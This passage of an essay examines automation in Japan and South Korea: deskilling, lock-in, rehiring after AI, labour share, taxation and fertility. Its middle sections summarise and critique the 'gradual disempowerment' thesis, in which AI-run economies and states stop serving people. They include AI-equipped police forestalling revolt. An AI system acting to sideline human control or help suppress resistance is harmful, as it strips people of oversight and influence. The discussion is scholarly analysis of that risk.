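*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the last figure was no different from the first. Among experienced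 doctors, the share hardly changed, at 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided results got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it before they were tested. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is plausible, but the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced ones were still learning over the two years, which could hide a loss. We can learn little from either study about people who have relied on AI for a decade.

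Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published tests of 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still fly well by hand, although they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. Office work depends more on this kind of thinking than on dexterity.

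*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 16 people, mostly from a Finnish IT company. For over ten years, the company's accountants had relied on a program that recorded its fixed assets and wrote down their value each year. In 2015 managers replaced the program and the general accounting system with a single system that did not automate this task. The accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets and found that they had forgotten much of how to do them. They thought mistakes were likely, and accountants can be legally responsible for this work.

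Nobody had noticed the loss of skill while the program was running. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that reliance on automation makes workers and their organisations complacent, and that both workers and managers can fail to notice that skills are being lost. An office that asks its own staff how hard it would be to go back to working without automation may therefore get the wrong answer.

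Even so, the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial and thought the team had just been caught off guard (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). The manager may have been right, because ten years of saved work could outweigh a bad year of relearning. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, accepts that organisations have to let obsolete skills go. He sees a problem when workers remain accountable for something they no longer understand. Officials who sign benefit decisions prepared by AI are in this position.

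### Beginners who never start

Only people who once had a skill can relearn it. The accountancy firm described earlier, which stopped hiring trainees, could usually fill its gap with experienced accountants from other firms. If most firms stopped at about the same time, there would be nobody to hire at any salary. The fall in young people's employment in South Korean industries exposed to AI makes this a realistic worry there.

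People can also stop learning a skill before any machine has taken over the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals have less reason to spend time and money on learning a task they expect a machine to take over. They put the money into AI instead, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

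Suppose training for a profession costs a student 15 million yen in fees and lost wages, and adds 30 million yen to her career earnings. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will take over the profession before she can earn anything from her training, the expected benefit falls to 12 million yen, less than the cost, and she chooses something else. If enough students reason this way, the profession will run short of people whether or not the AI turns out to be good, and employers will buy whatever AI is available. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found a similar effect in his model, in which rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

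In at least one well-known case, employers kept training people for work that AI was expected to take over. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. American hospitals kept training them, probably partly because they also need trainees for everyday work, and in the mid-2020s they were still short of radiologists. Training is less protected in jobs where beginners are mostly a cost to the employer.

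### Buildings, records and suppliers

Automation can change a workplace so much that owners would have to rebuild it before bringing people back. Once robots run a warehouse, its owner can narrow the aisles and save on lighting and heating. A care home built around sensors and a small night shift may have no room where six night staff could rest. The machines themselves are less of an obstacle because they wear out, and owners then have to decide whether to replace them. For that reason, Puffert calls lock-in from durable equipment the least interesting kind. Lock-in is more serious when equipment has to match other equipment. A railway doesn't replace all its track and trains at once, so it replaces each worn-out part with one of the same gauge, and the gauge remains after all the original parts are gone.

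Rules and records can also make dependence hard to reverse. A town hall with an AI system will write its procedures for that system, and after some years the old forms and manuals will be out of date. This matters less if the software follows explicit rules. Saitama's program for nursery places does, so the city could go back to sorting applications by hand if it found the staff. But if a language model had made years of decisions without written criteria, officials would have to work out the criteria again before they could take over.

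A shared supplier makes leaving even harder. Suppose AI and people would otherwise suit the office in the example equally well, and leaving would cost 300 million yen. The supplier could then raise its price by almost 15 million yen a year for 20 years before leaving became worthwhile. If neighbouring towns used the same system to exchange records, a town that left would also have to pay for a way to communicate with them. Spain has kept its own railway gauge because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars, even though the difference has grown more inconvenient as its economy has become tied to the rest of Europe.

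On the other hand, a common system can make it easier for everyone to leave together. North American railways had six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s and soon settled on one, partly because independent companies cooperated. If Japan's municipalities shared an AI platform, a single national decision could change how all of them worked. Without that decision, a town that wanted to leave the platform alone would be worse off than if it had bought its own software.

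### Employers who went back

The best evidence that automation can be reversed comes from companies that have brought people back. Ford let go of experienced engineers and relied on automated systems for quality checks. In June 2026 it said that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because the AI had fallen short. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that some were former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. Ford kept using the AI and credited both it and the engineers for improvements in quality.

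No one knows how common such returns are. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in Britain and the United States, commissioned by SHL, which sells recruitment tests. Nearly one in five of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. That seems too high to be typical, and SHL has a commercial interest in the result. The survey is more useful on the terms workers want for returning. Among returning workers, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted assurances about job security.

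Some employers may avoid that price. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that the research firm Forrester found 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects half of those cuts to be quietly reversed, with the work going abroad or to people on lower pay. The people who lost those jobs would then not get them back.

These companies could go back because they had dismissed people, and former employees who are still of working age, live nearby and remember the job are the cheapest people to recruit. Filling posts with AI only as workers retire is kinder than layoffs, but it may be harder to undo because it leaves no such group. Ten years later, the people who knew the work are in their seventies, and nobody younger has ever done it.

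### Costly, slow and impossible

People who say that a society could never go back from machine labour may mean that a reversal would be costly, slow or impossible. It is costly if money alone can bring it about. It is slow if it takes years whatever the budget, because people have to grow up, move or learn. It is impossible if no budget could achieve it within the lifetime of the people who want it.

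In factories, the main obstacle to returning to human labour is cost. Many people around the world can still weld and assemble by hand, and production lines need rebuilding every decade or two anyway. But a carmaker that made the change would face enormous costs, and its cars would become too expensive to compete. Few people would want it to try, though owners do bring back human judgement when machines miss faults, as Ford did.

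Human labour is easier to restore in care today, since robots do so little of the work. Staff still lift and bathe residents, and newcomers can learn the basics in months. Millions of people also care for relatives at home, so the skills exist outside the industry too. If a home that runs on 18 staff instead of 20 finds that its sensors are not good enough, it needs two more carers. Finding them takes time, but the number is small. Reversal would be harder if robots took over lifting and bathing and a generation of carers never learned to do them safely.

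A return to human labour is likely to be slowest in town halls. They need local knowledge, experience of rare cases and people willing to live in the area, and they cannot get any of these quickly. The smallest villages might never manage it, since a village of 500 that has lost its only engineer and its last clerk will probably not find replacements at any wage it could pay. But a neighbouring city or the prefecture could take over the work and put people in charge again, though not local people. For Japan or South Korea as a whole, none of the evidence shows that a return is impossible, since both could retrain people or admit migrants.

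Dependence that could be reversed slowly can still be permanent in practice. The office that needs 15 years to restore its posts would need successive councils to fund the same plan for almost four terms. Each council could save money by stopping, and most of the benefits would come after its term, so politicians who know this may never start.

### Keeping return possible

An institution that depends on machines can take steps to make a future return to human labour cheaper. Like insurance, these steps all cost money every year and help only if something goes wrong. The figures below continue the office example, with pay at 3.6 million yen a year.

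**Drills without the system.** Staff do the work by hand on set days. Airlines already do something like this, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged them to let pilots fly manually more often in suitable conditions. For an office with 30 staff, one day a month takes about 5% of working time, or 1.5 posts, and costs 5.4 million yen a year. Drills would also reveal lost skills before an emergency does, and could have done so for the Finnish company. They don't help much when nobody on the staff ever had the skill.

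A minimum staffing rule requires a certain number of workers however much the machines do. Japan has one for nursing homes, though the government has begun to relax it. Keeping 20 carers instead of the 18 that the looser rule allows costs a home with 60 residents 7.2 million yen a year. The greater harm comes when a home can't find enough carers and has to close beds to people who need them. Even a home that meets the minimum may have staff who no longer know how to do what the machines do.

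**Open formats.** A contract can require the supplier to store records and decision rules in a form that people and other companies' software can read, and to hand them over when the contract ends. This limits how far the supplier can raise its price. The requirement costs relatively little if the buyer insists on it before signing, though a small town may need outside help to write the clause. Imai's objection that standard software leaves towns less free also applies to standard formats.

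**Continued apprenticeships.** The office could keep 40 people instead of 30 and go on training beginners in work that AI could do. That would cut the time to restore all 60 posts from 15 years to 10. The ten extra people would cost 36 million yen a year, minus whatever the office saved by using AI less. Toyota has done this on a small scale. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up workstations in its Japanese factories where people made parts by hand, so that they would understand the process well enough to improve the machines. The training improved Toyota's production enough to cover its cost, and employers are most likely to keep apprenticeships going when that happens.

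Firms that pay to keep a reserve of skilled people have higher costs than competitors that don't. Few manufacturers will keep one for long unless a law requires all of them to, and that law wouldn't cover foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competitive pressure to push firms into giving AI more and more authority. Town halls have no competitors, and a national government could fund their reserve from general taxation. But the towns that would need it most have the fewest people to staff it, so it would probably have to be based in a larger city and serve a whole region.

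## How filling empty posts could cost people their influence

Keeping a reserve of skilled staff insures against machines that do the job badly. If the machines did it well and nobody had lost a job to them, the reserve might look like a waste of money. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still lose influence, even if no AI system rebelled and no employer meant harm. Their *Gradual Disempowerment* is the fullest account of how this could happen.

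### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want. These systems do so imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will, since states have murdered their own citizens and markets have supported human trafficking.

Kulveit and colleagues then distinguish two ways people keep these systems useful to themselves. People act explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also exert implicit pressure, because the systems cannot run without people. Shops stock coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers earn that money by working. Governments fund schools partly because they need skilled taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit pressure may matter more than votes, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

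Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea as an autocracy that had to educate its people and became a democracy about two generations later. In December 2024 its president declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed the president from office, it credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Members of parliament had the legal power to end martial law, but they could reach the chamber partly because soldiers held back, which an automated force would do only if someone had designed it to.

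The third claim is that both pressures weaken when AI takes over the work. Consumers without wages have less to spend, and workers have less power to strike when machines can replace them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to make sure its citizens can read. The fourth claim is that where a system already rewards harm, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did, for example by finding better ways to keep people looking at a screen.

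The fifth claim is that losses spread from one system to another. A company that profits from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to win rules and attitudes that bring it more profit. Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. If AI leaves people without wages and the government supports them, they depend on a state that needs them less than before. The state then has the economic leverage over its people that they used to have over the state.

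"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) concludes that if enough of society's systems, such as the economy and the state, drift away from serving people at the same time, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends most on the third claim. States already look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working relatives who pay taxes and would object if pensioners were neglected. No country has yet tested that answer.

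### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or get richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. The economy grows, so the loss is easy to miss. They compare people in this situation to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools for making and sharing traditional art than ever, but little influence in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because producers stop making things that only people buy.

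For Japan and South Korea, relative disempowerment seems much the more likely of the two. A shrinking population leaves land unused, and Japan already has about nine million empty homes. Energy is a more plausible source of pressure, since Japan imports most of its fuel and data centres compete with households for electricity. But a pensioner whose income keeps up with prices can still pay for electricity. Relative disempowerment means that people lose the role of deciding, which is one of the four meanings of humanity's place set out at the beginning, and this can happen to people who live very well.

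### Forty years of retirements

In a hypothetical country, people do 95 of every 100 units of work in the first year and machines do five. No employer dismisses anyone. Human work falls by 1.5% a year because more people retire than start work, and machine work grows by 10% a year. After t years, people do 95 × 0.985^t units and machines do 5 × 1.10^t.

| Year | People | Machines | Total | Human share |
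|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 95% |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 86% |
| 20 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 103.9 | 68% |
| 30 | 60.4 | 87.2 | 147.6 | 41% |
| 40 | 51.9 | 226.3 | 278.2 | 19% |

For the first ten years, the machines do not replace retiring workers fast enough, so less work gets done each year. People in this country would complain of a labour shortage and welcome more robots. The amount of work done returns to its starting level in about year 18, and in year 27 machines start doing more of it than people.

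By year 40, human work has fallen by 43 units and machine work has grown by 221. If machines had only replaced people who retired, total work would have stayed at 100 units and people would still be doing 52% of it. The further fall to 19% comes from machines doing work that no person ever did. A government could therefore keep a promise that machines will only fill empty posts and still see the human share fall sharply, unless the promise also covered new work.

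Both growth rates are assumptions. A fall of 1.5% a year matches only the worst years in Japan's projections, where the average fall from 2025 to 2070 is about 1.1% a year. Machine work could grow much more slowly than 10% a year, as Japan's factory robots do now, or much faster, as the government's targets for AI robots assume. If machine work grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, people would still do about 60% of the work after 40 years.

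The decline might not be smooth either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of how firms combine people and AI, describes two cases. If firms do best with a mixture of people and machines, they gradually reduce the human part as AI improves. If every firm is either all-human or all-machine, a small improvement in AI can make the machine-only firms cheaper and drive all the human-only firms out of business at once. This could happen to a town's taxi companies if driverless fleets arrived. Their workers would lose their jobs, so AI would no longer be filling only vacant posts.

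#### From work to income

People who do 19% of the work do not necessarily get 19% of the income, because income depends on price as well as quantity. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a model fitted to the European Union, writes the labour share of the private sector as

ℓ = 1 − I × (R/A)^(1−σ)

Here I is the share of tasks that machines do, and R/A is the cost of a task done by a machine, relative to the average price of all tasks. σ measures how readily buyers shift their spending towards whatever becomes cheaper.

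Suppose machines do 80% of tasks at a quarter of the average price. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, workers get 20% of the income. If σ is 0.5, they get 1 − 0.8 × √0.25, or 60%, because buyers still need the tasks that only people can do and pay a lot for them. If σ is above 1, workers get less than 20%. An ageing country may be nearer to the 60% case while robots can't do personal care, because cheap software doesn't reduce the number of people who need help bathing.

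In this model, further automation lowers the labour share of the private sector whatever the value of σ. Rising wages can increase the share of government spending that goes to public employees, which could offset some of the loss. With figures for the EU as a whole or for any of its members, the offset is too small to reverse the fall.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI raises wages while reducing labour's share of income over a realistic range of assumptions. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified path in which wages grow for years and then collapse shortly before machines can do every task.

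#### From work to power

Workers have power partly because they can refuse to work. Ten engineers who keep a city's water running would have more leverage in a strike than a thousand shop assistants. Machines can therefore raise the bargaining power of the workers who remain, at least until the machines can do those workers' jobs too. Many people also have power without working, as voters or owners.

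A trade union can lose power without anyone breaking it or cutting its members' pay. Suppose 100 workers run a factory and a strike stops it completely. Over twenty years, half of them retire and robots take over their posts. A strike by the remaining 50 might now stop only half of the production, so the owner has much less to fear from it. But if the robots' half of the production line depends on the 50 workers, they can still stop everything.

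### Pay and profits so far

The labour shortage has given workers in Japan more bargaining power. According to the labour ministry (厚生労働省), the final tally of the 2026 wage round by Japan's largest union federation shows an average rise of 5.01%, and 4.69% at smaller firms, the highest for them since at least 2013. Japan Today's *Major Japanese firms agree to raise wages by over 5%* attributes the third such rise in a row at large firms to good profits and the shortage of workers. But prices rose faster than wages, so real wages fell for four years in a row up to 2025, according to 野石 (2026), *令和8年版「労働経済の分析」（労働経済白書）を読む*, a summary of the ministry's yearly white paper. The summary also reports that Japanese firms invested 42% less in their people in 2021 than in 1995, while their profits more than tripled.

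Labour's share of the value that large Japanese companies add has fallen since 2009 and is now below 50%, while dividends have grown to just over 20%, according to the research institute 第一生命経済研究所 (2026). The institute warns against concluding that shareholders have taken the workers' share. In a companion note, it finds no clear tendency for companies that pay shareholders more to pay staff less, and companies that add a lot of value tend to pay both more (第一生命経済研究所). Changes in the mix of industries and companies could explain some of the fall in labour's share.

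South Korea's figures changed much faster. Employees' pay, including employers' insurance contributions, fell from 47.9% of GDP to 41.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. 박 and 김 (2026) calculated from central bank data, in *반도체 초호황의 역설…GDP에서 ‘노동 몫’ 역대 최저*, that this was the lowest share since comparable quarterly figures began in 2010. The operating surplus, which goes to companies and the self-employed, rose from 43.9% to 51.9%.

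This fall came about because the AI boom had sharply raised the profits of South Korea's chip makers, and robots had little to do with it. Pay's share had risen slowly from 2010 to 2023, even though South Korean factories used more robots per worker than those in any other country. The share may recover when the chip boom ends. But it fell by almost seven points within a year while the country's workers were doing much the same jobs as before, so a count of who does the work would not have shown the change.

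Kulveit and colleagues described the labour share of the US economy as stable at around 60% for over a century. But a narrower official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics) reported a further fall the next quarter. Most of this decline happened before generative AI existed. If people kept their votes and freedoms through it, a falling labour share alone is poor evidence of disempowerment.

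### States that do not need their people's taxes

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a process that, like incremental substitution, starts without dismissals. Companies first stop hiring beginners because AI does their work. They then thin out the more senior levels, and large layoffs come later, often after a recession gives managers a reason. The fall in young people's employment in South Korean industries exposed to AI resembles the first stage.

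Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten leaders' hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing what its people earn, and so gets no return on its schools.

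But their own evidence is mixed. They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how threatened each ruler felt, and so how much he needed to win people over. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI systems by the amount of text they process, lists Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

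Norway did better still. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Japan and South Korea are already democratic, which is one of the better reasons to expect that their institutions could survive a shift to income from AI.

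Drago and Laine think AI would be harder to manage than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to educate people for when it is gone, and a ruler funded by oil still needs soldiers and officials. AI could replace both, which would give rulers less reason to fear the people. *Position* concludes that governments must pass taxes on AI early, while they still have a reason to care.

#### Taxes in Japan

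Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A country whose revenue came mainly from AI companies would be becoming more like these oil states.

Japan is a long way from that, because the state still depends heavily on people in work. Companies declared a record 118.9 trillion yen of taxable income for the year to March 2026, up 16%, and owed 22.0 trillion yen in corporate tax, according to 日本時事新聞's *法人の申告所得、過去最高の118兆9000億円 前年度から16％増 税額も21兆9962億円で最高* (2026). Social insurance contributions, which employees and their employers mostly pay out of wages, are expected to total about 87.3 trillion yen in fiscal 2026, according to another report by 第一生命経済研究所. Corporate tax is only a fifth of the two combined, before counting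 income tax or the consumption tax that retired people also pay.

The trend is less reassuring. Contributions, which come mainly from wages, are set to grow by 19% between 2020 and 2026, while national income grows by 31%. An ageing country faces this problem early, because it needs more money for pensions and care from fewer workers. In its 2026 economic plan, the Japanese government aims to stop the contribution rates of working-age people from rising and then to lower them. If it makes up the difference with taxes on profits, it will ease the burden on young workers and also depend less on them.

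### Older voters

Politicians in Japan cannot win without older voters. People aged 65 and over are almost 30% of the population and about a third of adults, and they vote more than the young do. In the 2024 general election, about 68% of people in their sixties voted, compared with 35% of people in their twenties.

Japan's pensioners are the best available evidence that votes can replace the bargaining power that comes from work. Japan introduced public long-term care insurance in 2000, and the number of people who qualify for care has nearly tripled since, whereas pensioners should have been losing influence for decades if it came mainly from work. An important limit to this evidence is that workers pay for those benefits and expect to receive them in their turn.

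Machines in an ageing country also do work that voters have asked for. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy busy with calculations that mean nothing to people, but parliaments and councils choose what care robots, pipe inspections and benefit systems are for, and governments pay for much of the work. In the example above, the 43 units of work that people stopped doing are of this publicly chosen kind. The extra 178 units that machines do by year 40 may not be, since they might go to exports or to running other machines.

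Policies that lead to relative disempowerment could win elections with the support of older voters. An 80-year-old who waits too long for help at night has good reason to vote for robots, but little reason to vote for training clerks who will be useful in 2055. A government that listened to her would protect pensions and services but let human roles disappear, and she would be right to think it had served her well.

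Votes also can't do much if nobody stands for office. Small Japanese towns already struggle to find council candidates, and the officials who advise those councils are retiring too. If a council gets its options, forecasts and draft rules from one AI system, it still votes, but only on what that system produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect democratic procedures to lose their meaning in roughly this way, without anyone abolishing them.

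### Owning the machines

If machines earn the income, people could receive it by owning the machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could act, says the returns from automation have to go somewhere and treats where they go as a political question. Pensioners already own shares indirectly through pension funds. Japan's public pension fund, for example, held about 250 trillion yen in March 2025 and aims to keep half of it in shares, split equally between Japanese and foreign ones.

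That comes to about two million yen per resident, roughly a twentieth of what Norway's fund holds per person. Japanese households own much more than the pension fund does, but in 2025 they kept about half of their financial assets in cash and bank deposits. Deposits earn interest, but they don't give households a share of a robot maker's profits or a vote at its shareholder meetings.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) concludes that a falling labour share necessarily widens inequality, even if average wages rise, because a few people own most of the capital. This holds only while ownership stays so uneven, and Norway has spread ownership of its oil wealth more widely. Japan and South Korea may find it harder to do the same with capital the longer they wait. Each generation has so few children that the average heir in Japan would inherit almost twice as much as if generations were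 the same size, while people whose parents owned nothing would still inherit nothing.

Companies could also give workers shares. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate more than is good for them as a group. If ten firms sell to one another's workers, a firm that replaces its staff saves all of their wages but loses only about a tenth of their spending. Profit-sharing makes each firm automate somewhat less, because its workers keep spending and the firm bears more of the harm it causes. Some excess automation remains, because an agreement between one firm and its own workers cannot cover the sales that its rivals lose. Profit-sharing also doesn't help people the firm never hired.

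The influence that comes from ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew. Japanese savers who owned only Japanese companies could similarly fall behind if most of the profits from AI went to American and Chinese ones. The pension fund's foreign shares are some protection.

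Property also depends on law. Kulveit and colleagues' objection to redistribution applies here too, because owners who have nothing else the state needs would have to rely on the state to respect their claims. Votes and ownership can protect each other where courts work, but they are weaker if both depend on officials and police whom AI has replaced.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out conflict. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes the loss of influence worse, and nobody resists effectively. Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have struck over the use of AI and demanded rules on it. Jedlička expects many of the workers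 AI displaces to be highly skilled and so better able to organise.

He also doubts that the same smooth decline would happen everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Reactions to expected AI, such as fear, could also become strong enough to redirect or stop its development before the feared systems exist, a point he calls the "social singularity". If a warning about disempowerment is widely believed, people might therefore prevent it.

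Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this, because they consider revolt and expect AI-equipped police to predict and stop it. History also supports them more than Jedlička allows. The machines stayed, and he says himself that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that the gradual account could prove right for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His argument gives strong reason to doubt that people would lose their influence smoothly, but weaker reason to doubt that they would lose it in the end.

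Jedlička's argument is harder to apply to vacancies, because his mechanisms depend on people having a grievance. The textile workers had a trade to defend. A town clerk who retires at 65 with a pension has lost nothing, and nobody is left in her post to organise a protest. Hyundai's union resisted a humanoid robot, as he would predict, but it was defending members who held the jobs.

Young people who cannot get a first job are the most likely to object, and money might not satisfy them. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research in which welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from moving towards populist parties, and suggests that people may also want the status and purpose that work gives them. The same may be true of the young South Koreans who have stopped looking for work. But young people are a shrinking share of voters in both countries, so any movement they started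 would need support from their parents' and grandparents' generations.

A small group of workers can still win a dispute if the country depends on them. In February 2024, thousands of South Korean trainee doctors walked out over a plan to admit 2,000 more medical students a year. Hospitals cancelled operations, and the government eventually returned the 2026 intake to its old level. The doctors had that power because an ageing country could not do without them. But the dispute also gave the government a reason to want medical AI, so resisting in this way can lead to workers being replaced sooner.

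## Whether machine labour speeds or slows population decline

People who lose their work or their political influence can still have children. The English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs, for example, did not die out. A population disappears only if one generation after another has too few children to replace itself, and machines that do people's work could make that more or less likely.

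### The arithmetic of generations

Without migration, each generation's size relative to the last is the total fertility rate divided by the replacement level of about 2.1. South Korea's rate in 2025 was 0.8, and 0.8 ÷ 2.1 is about 0.38. If the rate stayed there, 100 people would have about 38 children and 15 grandchildren.

| Total fertility rate | Parents | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
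|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (South Korea, 2025) | 100 | 38 | 15 | 6 |
| 1.14 (Japan, 2025) | 100 | 54 | 29 | 16 |
| 1.66 (United States, 2020) | 100 | 79 | 62 | 49 |
| 2.1 (replacement level) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Women in Japan and South Korea have their children at about 32 or 33 on average. At current fertility rates, the population would eventually shrink by about 2% a year in Japan and 3% in South Korea.

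A higher fertility rate slows the decline but doesn't end it if the rate stays below replacement. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would still be 29% smaller than the one before. Even after fertility returns to replacement level, the population keeps falling for decades as the larger, older generations die. Suppose 100 grandparents, 38 parents and 15 children are alive, 153 people in all, and the children grow up to have just enough children to replace themselves. A generation later there are 38 + 15 + 15 = 68 people, and after another generation the population settles at 45. Getting back to generations of 100 would require fertility above replacement. At three children per woman, it would take over five generations, or about 150 years.

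### Less pressure on governments

A government that cannot staff its hospitals has a strong reason to help people have children or to admit migrants, and machines that do the work weaken that reason. There is some sign of this happening with migration. Automation lets South Korea's government avoid a politically sensitive debate about admitting more people, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Robots bring profit — and unease — to South Korea's shaky labour market*. In Japan, Kimi Onoda called for a lower cap on foreign workers because of AI.

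Neither government has given up on raising births. Japan set a target of 10 million robots, but in late 2023 it also adopted a plan to spend an extra 3.6 trillion yen a year on families. It is unclear whether such spending works. Births in Japan fell by about 8% between 2023 and 2025, and the small rise in early 2026 is too recent to credit to the plan.

By its own count, South Korea's government spent about 280 trillion won to counter low births between 2006 and 2021, while the fertility rate fell from 1.13 to 0.81. The total overstates what families received, since a 2024 review found that only about half of the 2023 budget went on measures directly related to births. Still, the economist Wookun Kim compared South Korean districts that introduced baby bonuses at different times, and found that the national fertility rate in 2015 would have been a few per cent lower without them.

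The rate has since risen from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.8 in 2025. The demographer Lee Sang-lim told AFP that it was "very difficult" to credit the latest policies, because several began less than nine months before births picked up (Arab News, *South Korea welcomes rare baby bump as population shrinks*). An official at the data ministry pointed instead to the unusually large generation born in the early 1990s, now at the usual age for having children. Attitudes may also have changed slightly. Taipei Times (2026) reports that 52.5% of South Koreans viewed marriage positively in 2024, up from 50.1% in 2022.

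OECD's *Korea's Unborn Future* judged South Korea's recent rise in births most likely a temporary after-effect of the pandemic. That explanation looks less likely now that births have risen for 27 months in a row, but they may fall again because women born in the early 1990s will soon pass their peak childbearing years. The OECD argues that births declined over the long term because, as women's education and careers improved, having a child meant giving up more income and career progress. A baby bonus makes up for little of that loss.

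### Robots, jobs and marriage

Machines could lower births by making it harder for young people to earn enough to start a family. Studies of this possibility have looked at industrial robots, and the best-known one is American.

*Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) followed 741 commuting zones from 2005 to 2016. It estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry. Local changes in family life might coincide with robot adoption for other reasons, so the study used robot adoption in nine European countries as an instrument.

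Anelli and colleagues report the effect of one standard deviation more exposure to robots, or 1.9 more robots per thousand workers. Men's income fell by 5.8%, while women's fell by 1.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Divorce rose by 9% and cohabitation by 10%. Births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%, so the overall birth rate did not change. The researchers think women gained less from marrying as men's earnings fell closer to their own.

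The effect found in the United States would probably reduce births in Japan or South Korea, where people rarely have children without marrying. In the United States, additional births outside marriage made up for those lost within it. Only about 2% of Japanese births are outside marriage. If the same percentage changes applied to 1,000 Japanese births, married couples would have about 118 fewer children and unmarried women only three more, a net fall of over 11%. This calculation is crude because the study counts a birth as lost to marriage even when a couple has the child without marrying, and because robots reduced employment in the United States but seem to have raised it in Japan.

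The closest evidence from East Asia comes from China. In *工业机器人应用如何影响年轻人婚育行为?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2023) compared counties using census data from 2005, 2010 and 2015, with robot use in Germany as the instrumental variable. Women aged 20 to 40 had an average of 1,413 children per thousand. The economists calculate that doubling a county's exposure to robots lowers this by about 19, but their regression uses the logarithm of exposure, so a strict reading gives about 14, or 1%. With more exposure, people also married slightly later and divorced more often.

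The estimate pointed in the same direction in every check, but its size varied widely. It fell by almost half with a wider age range and more than tripled when the analysis used cities instead of counties. China was also limiting most couples' births throughout the period, so the result is a poor guide to how people respond when they can choose how many children to have.

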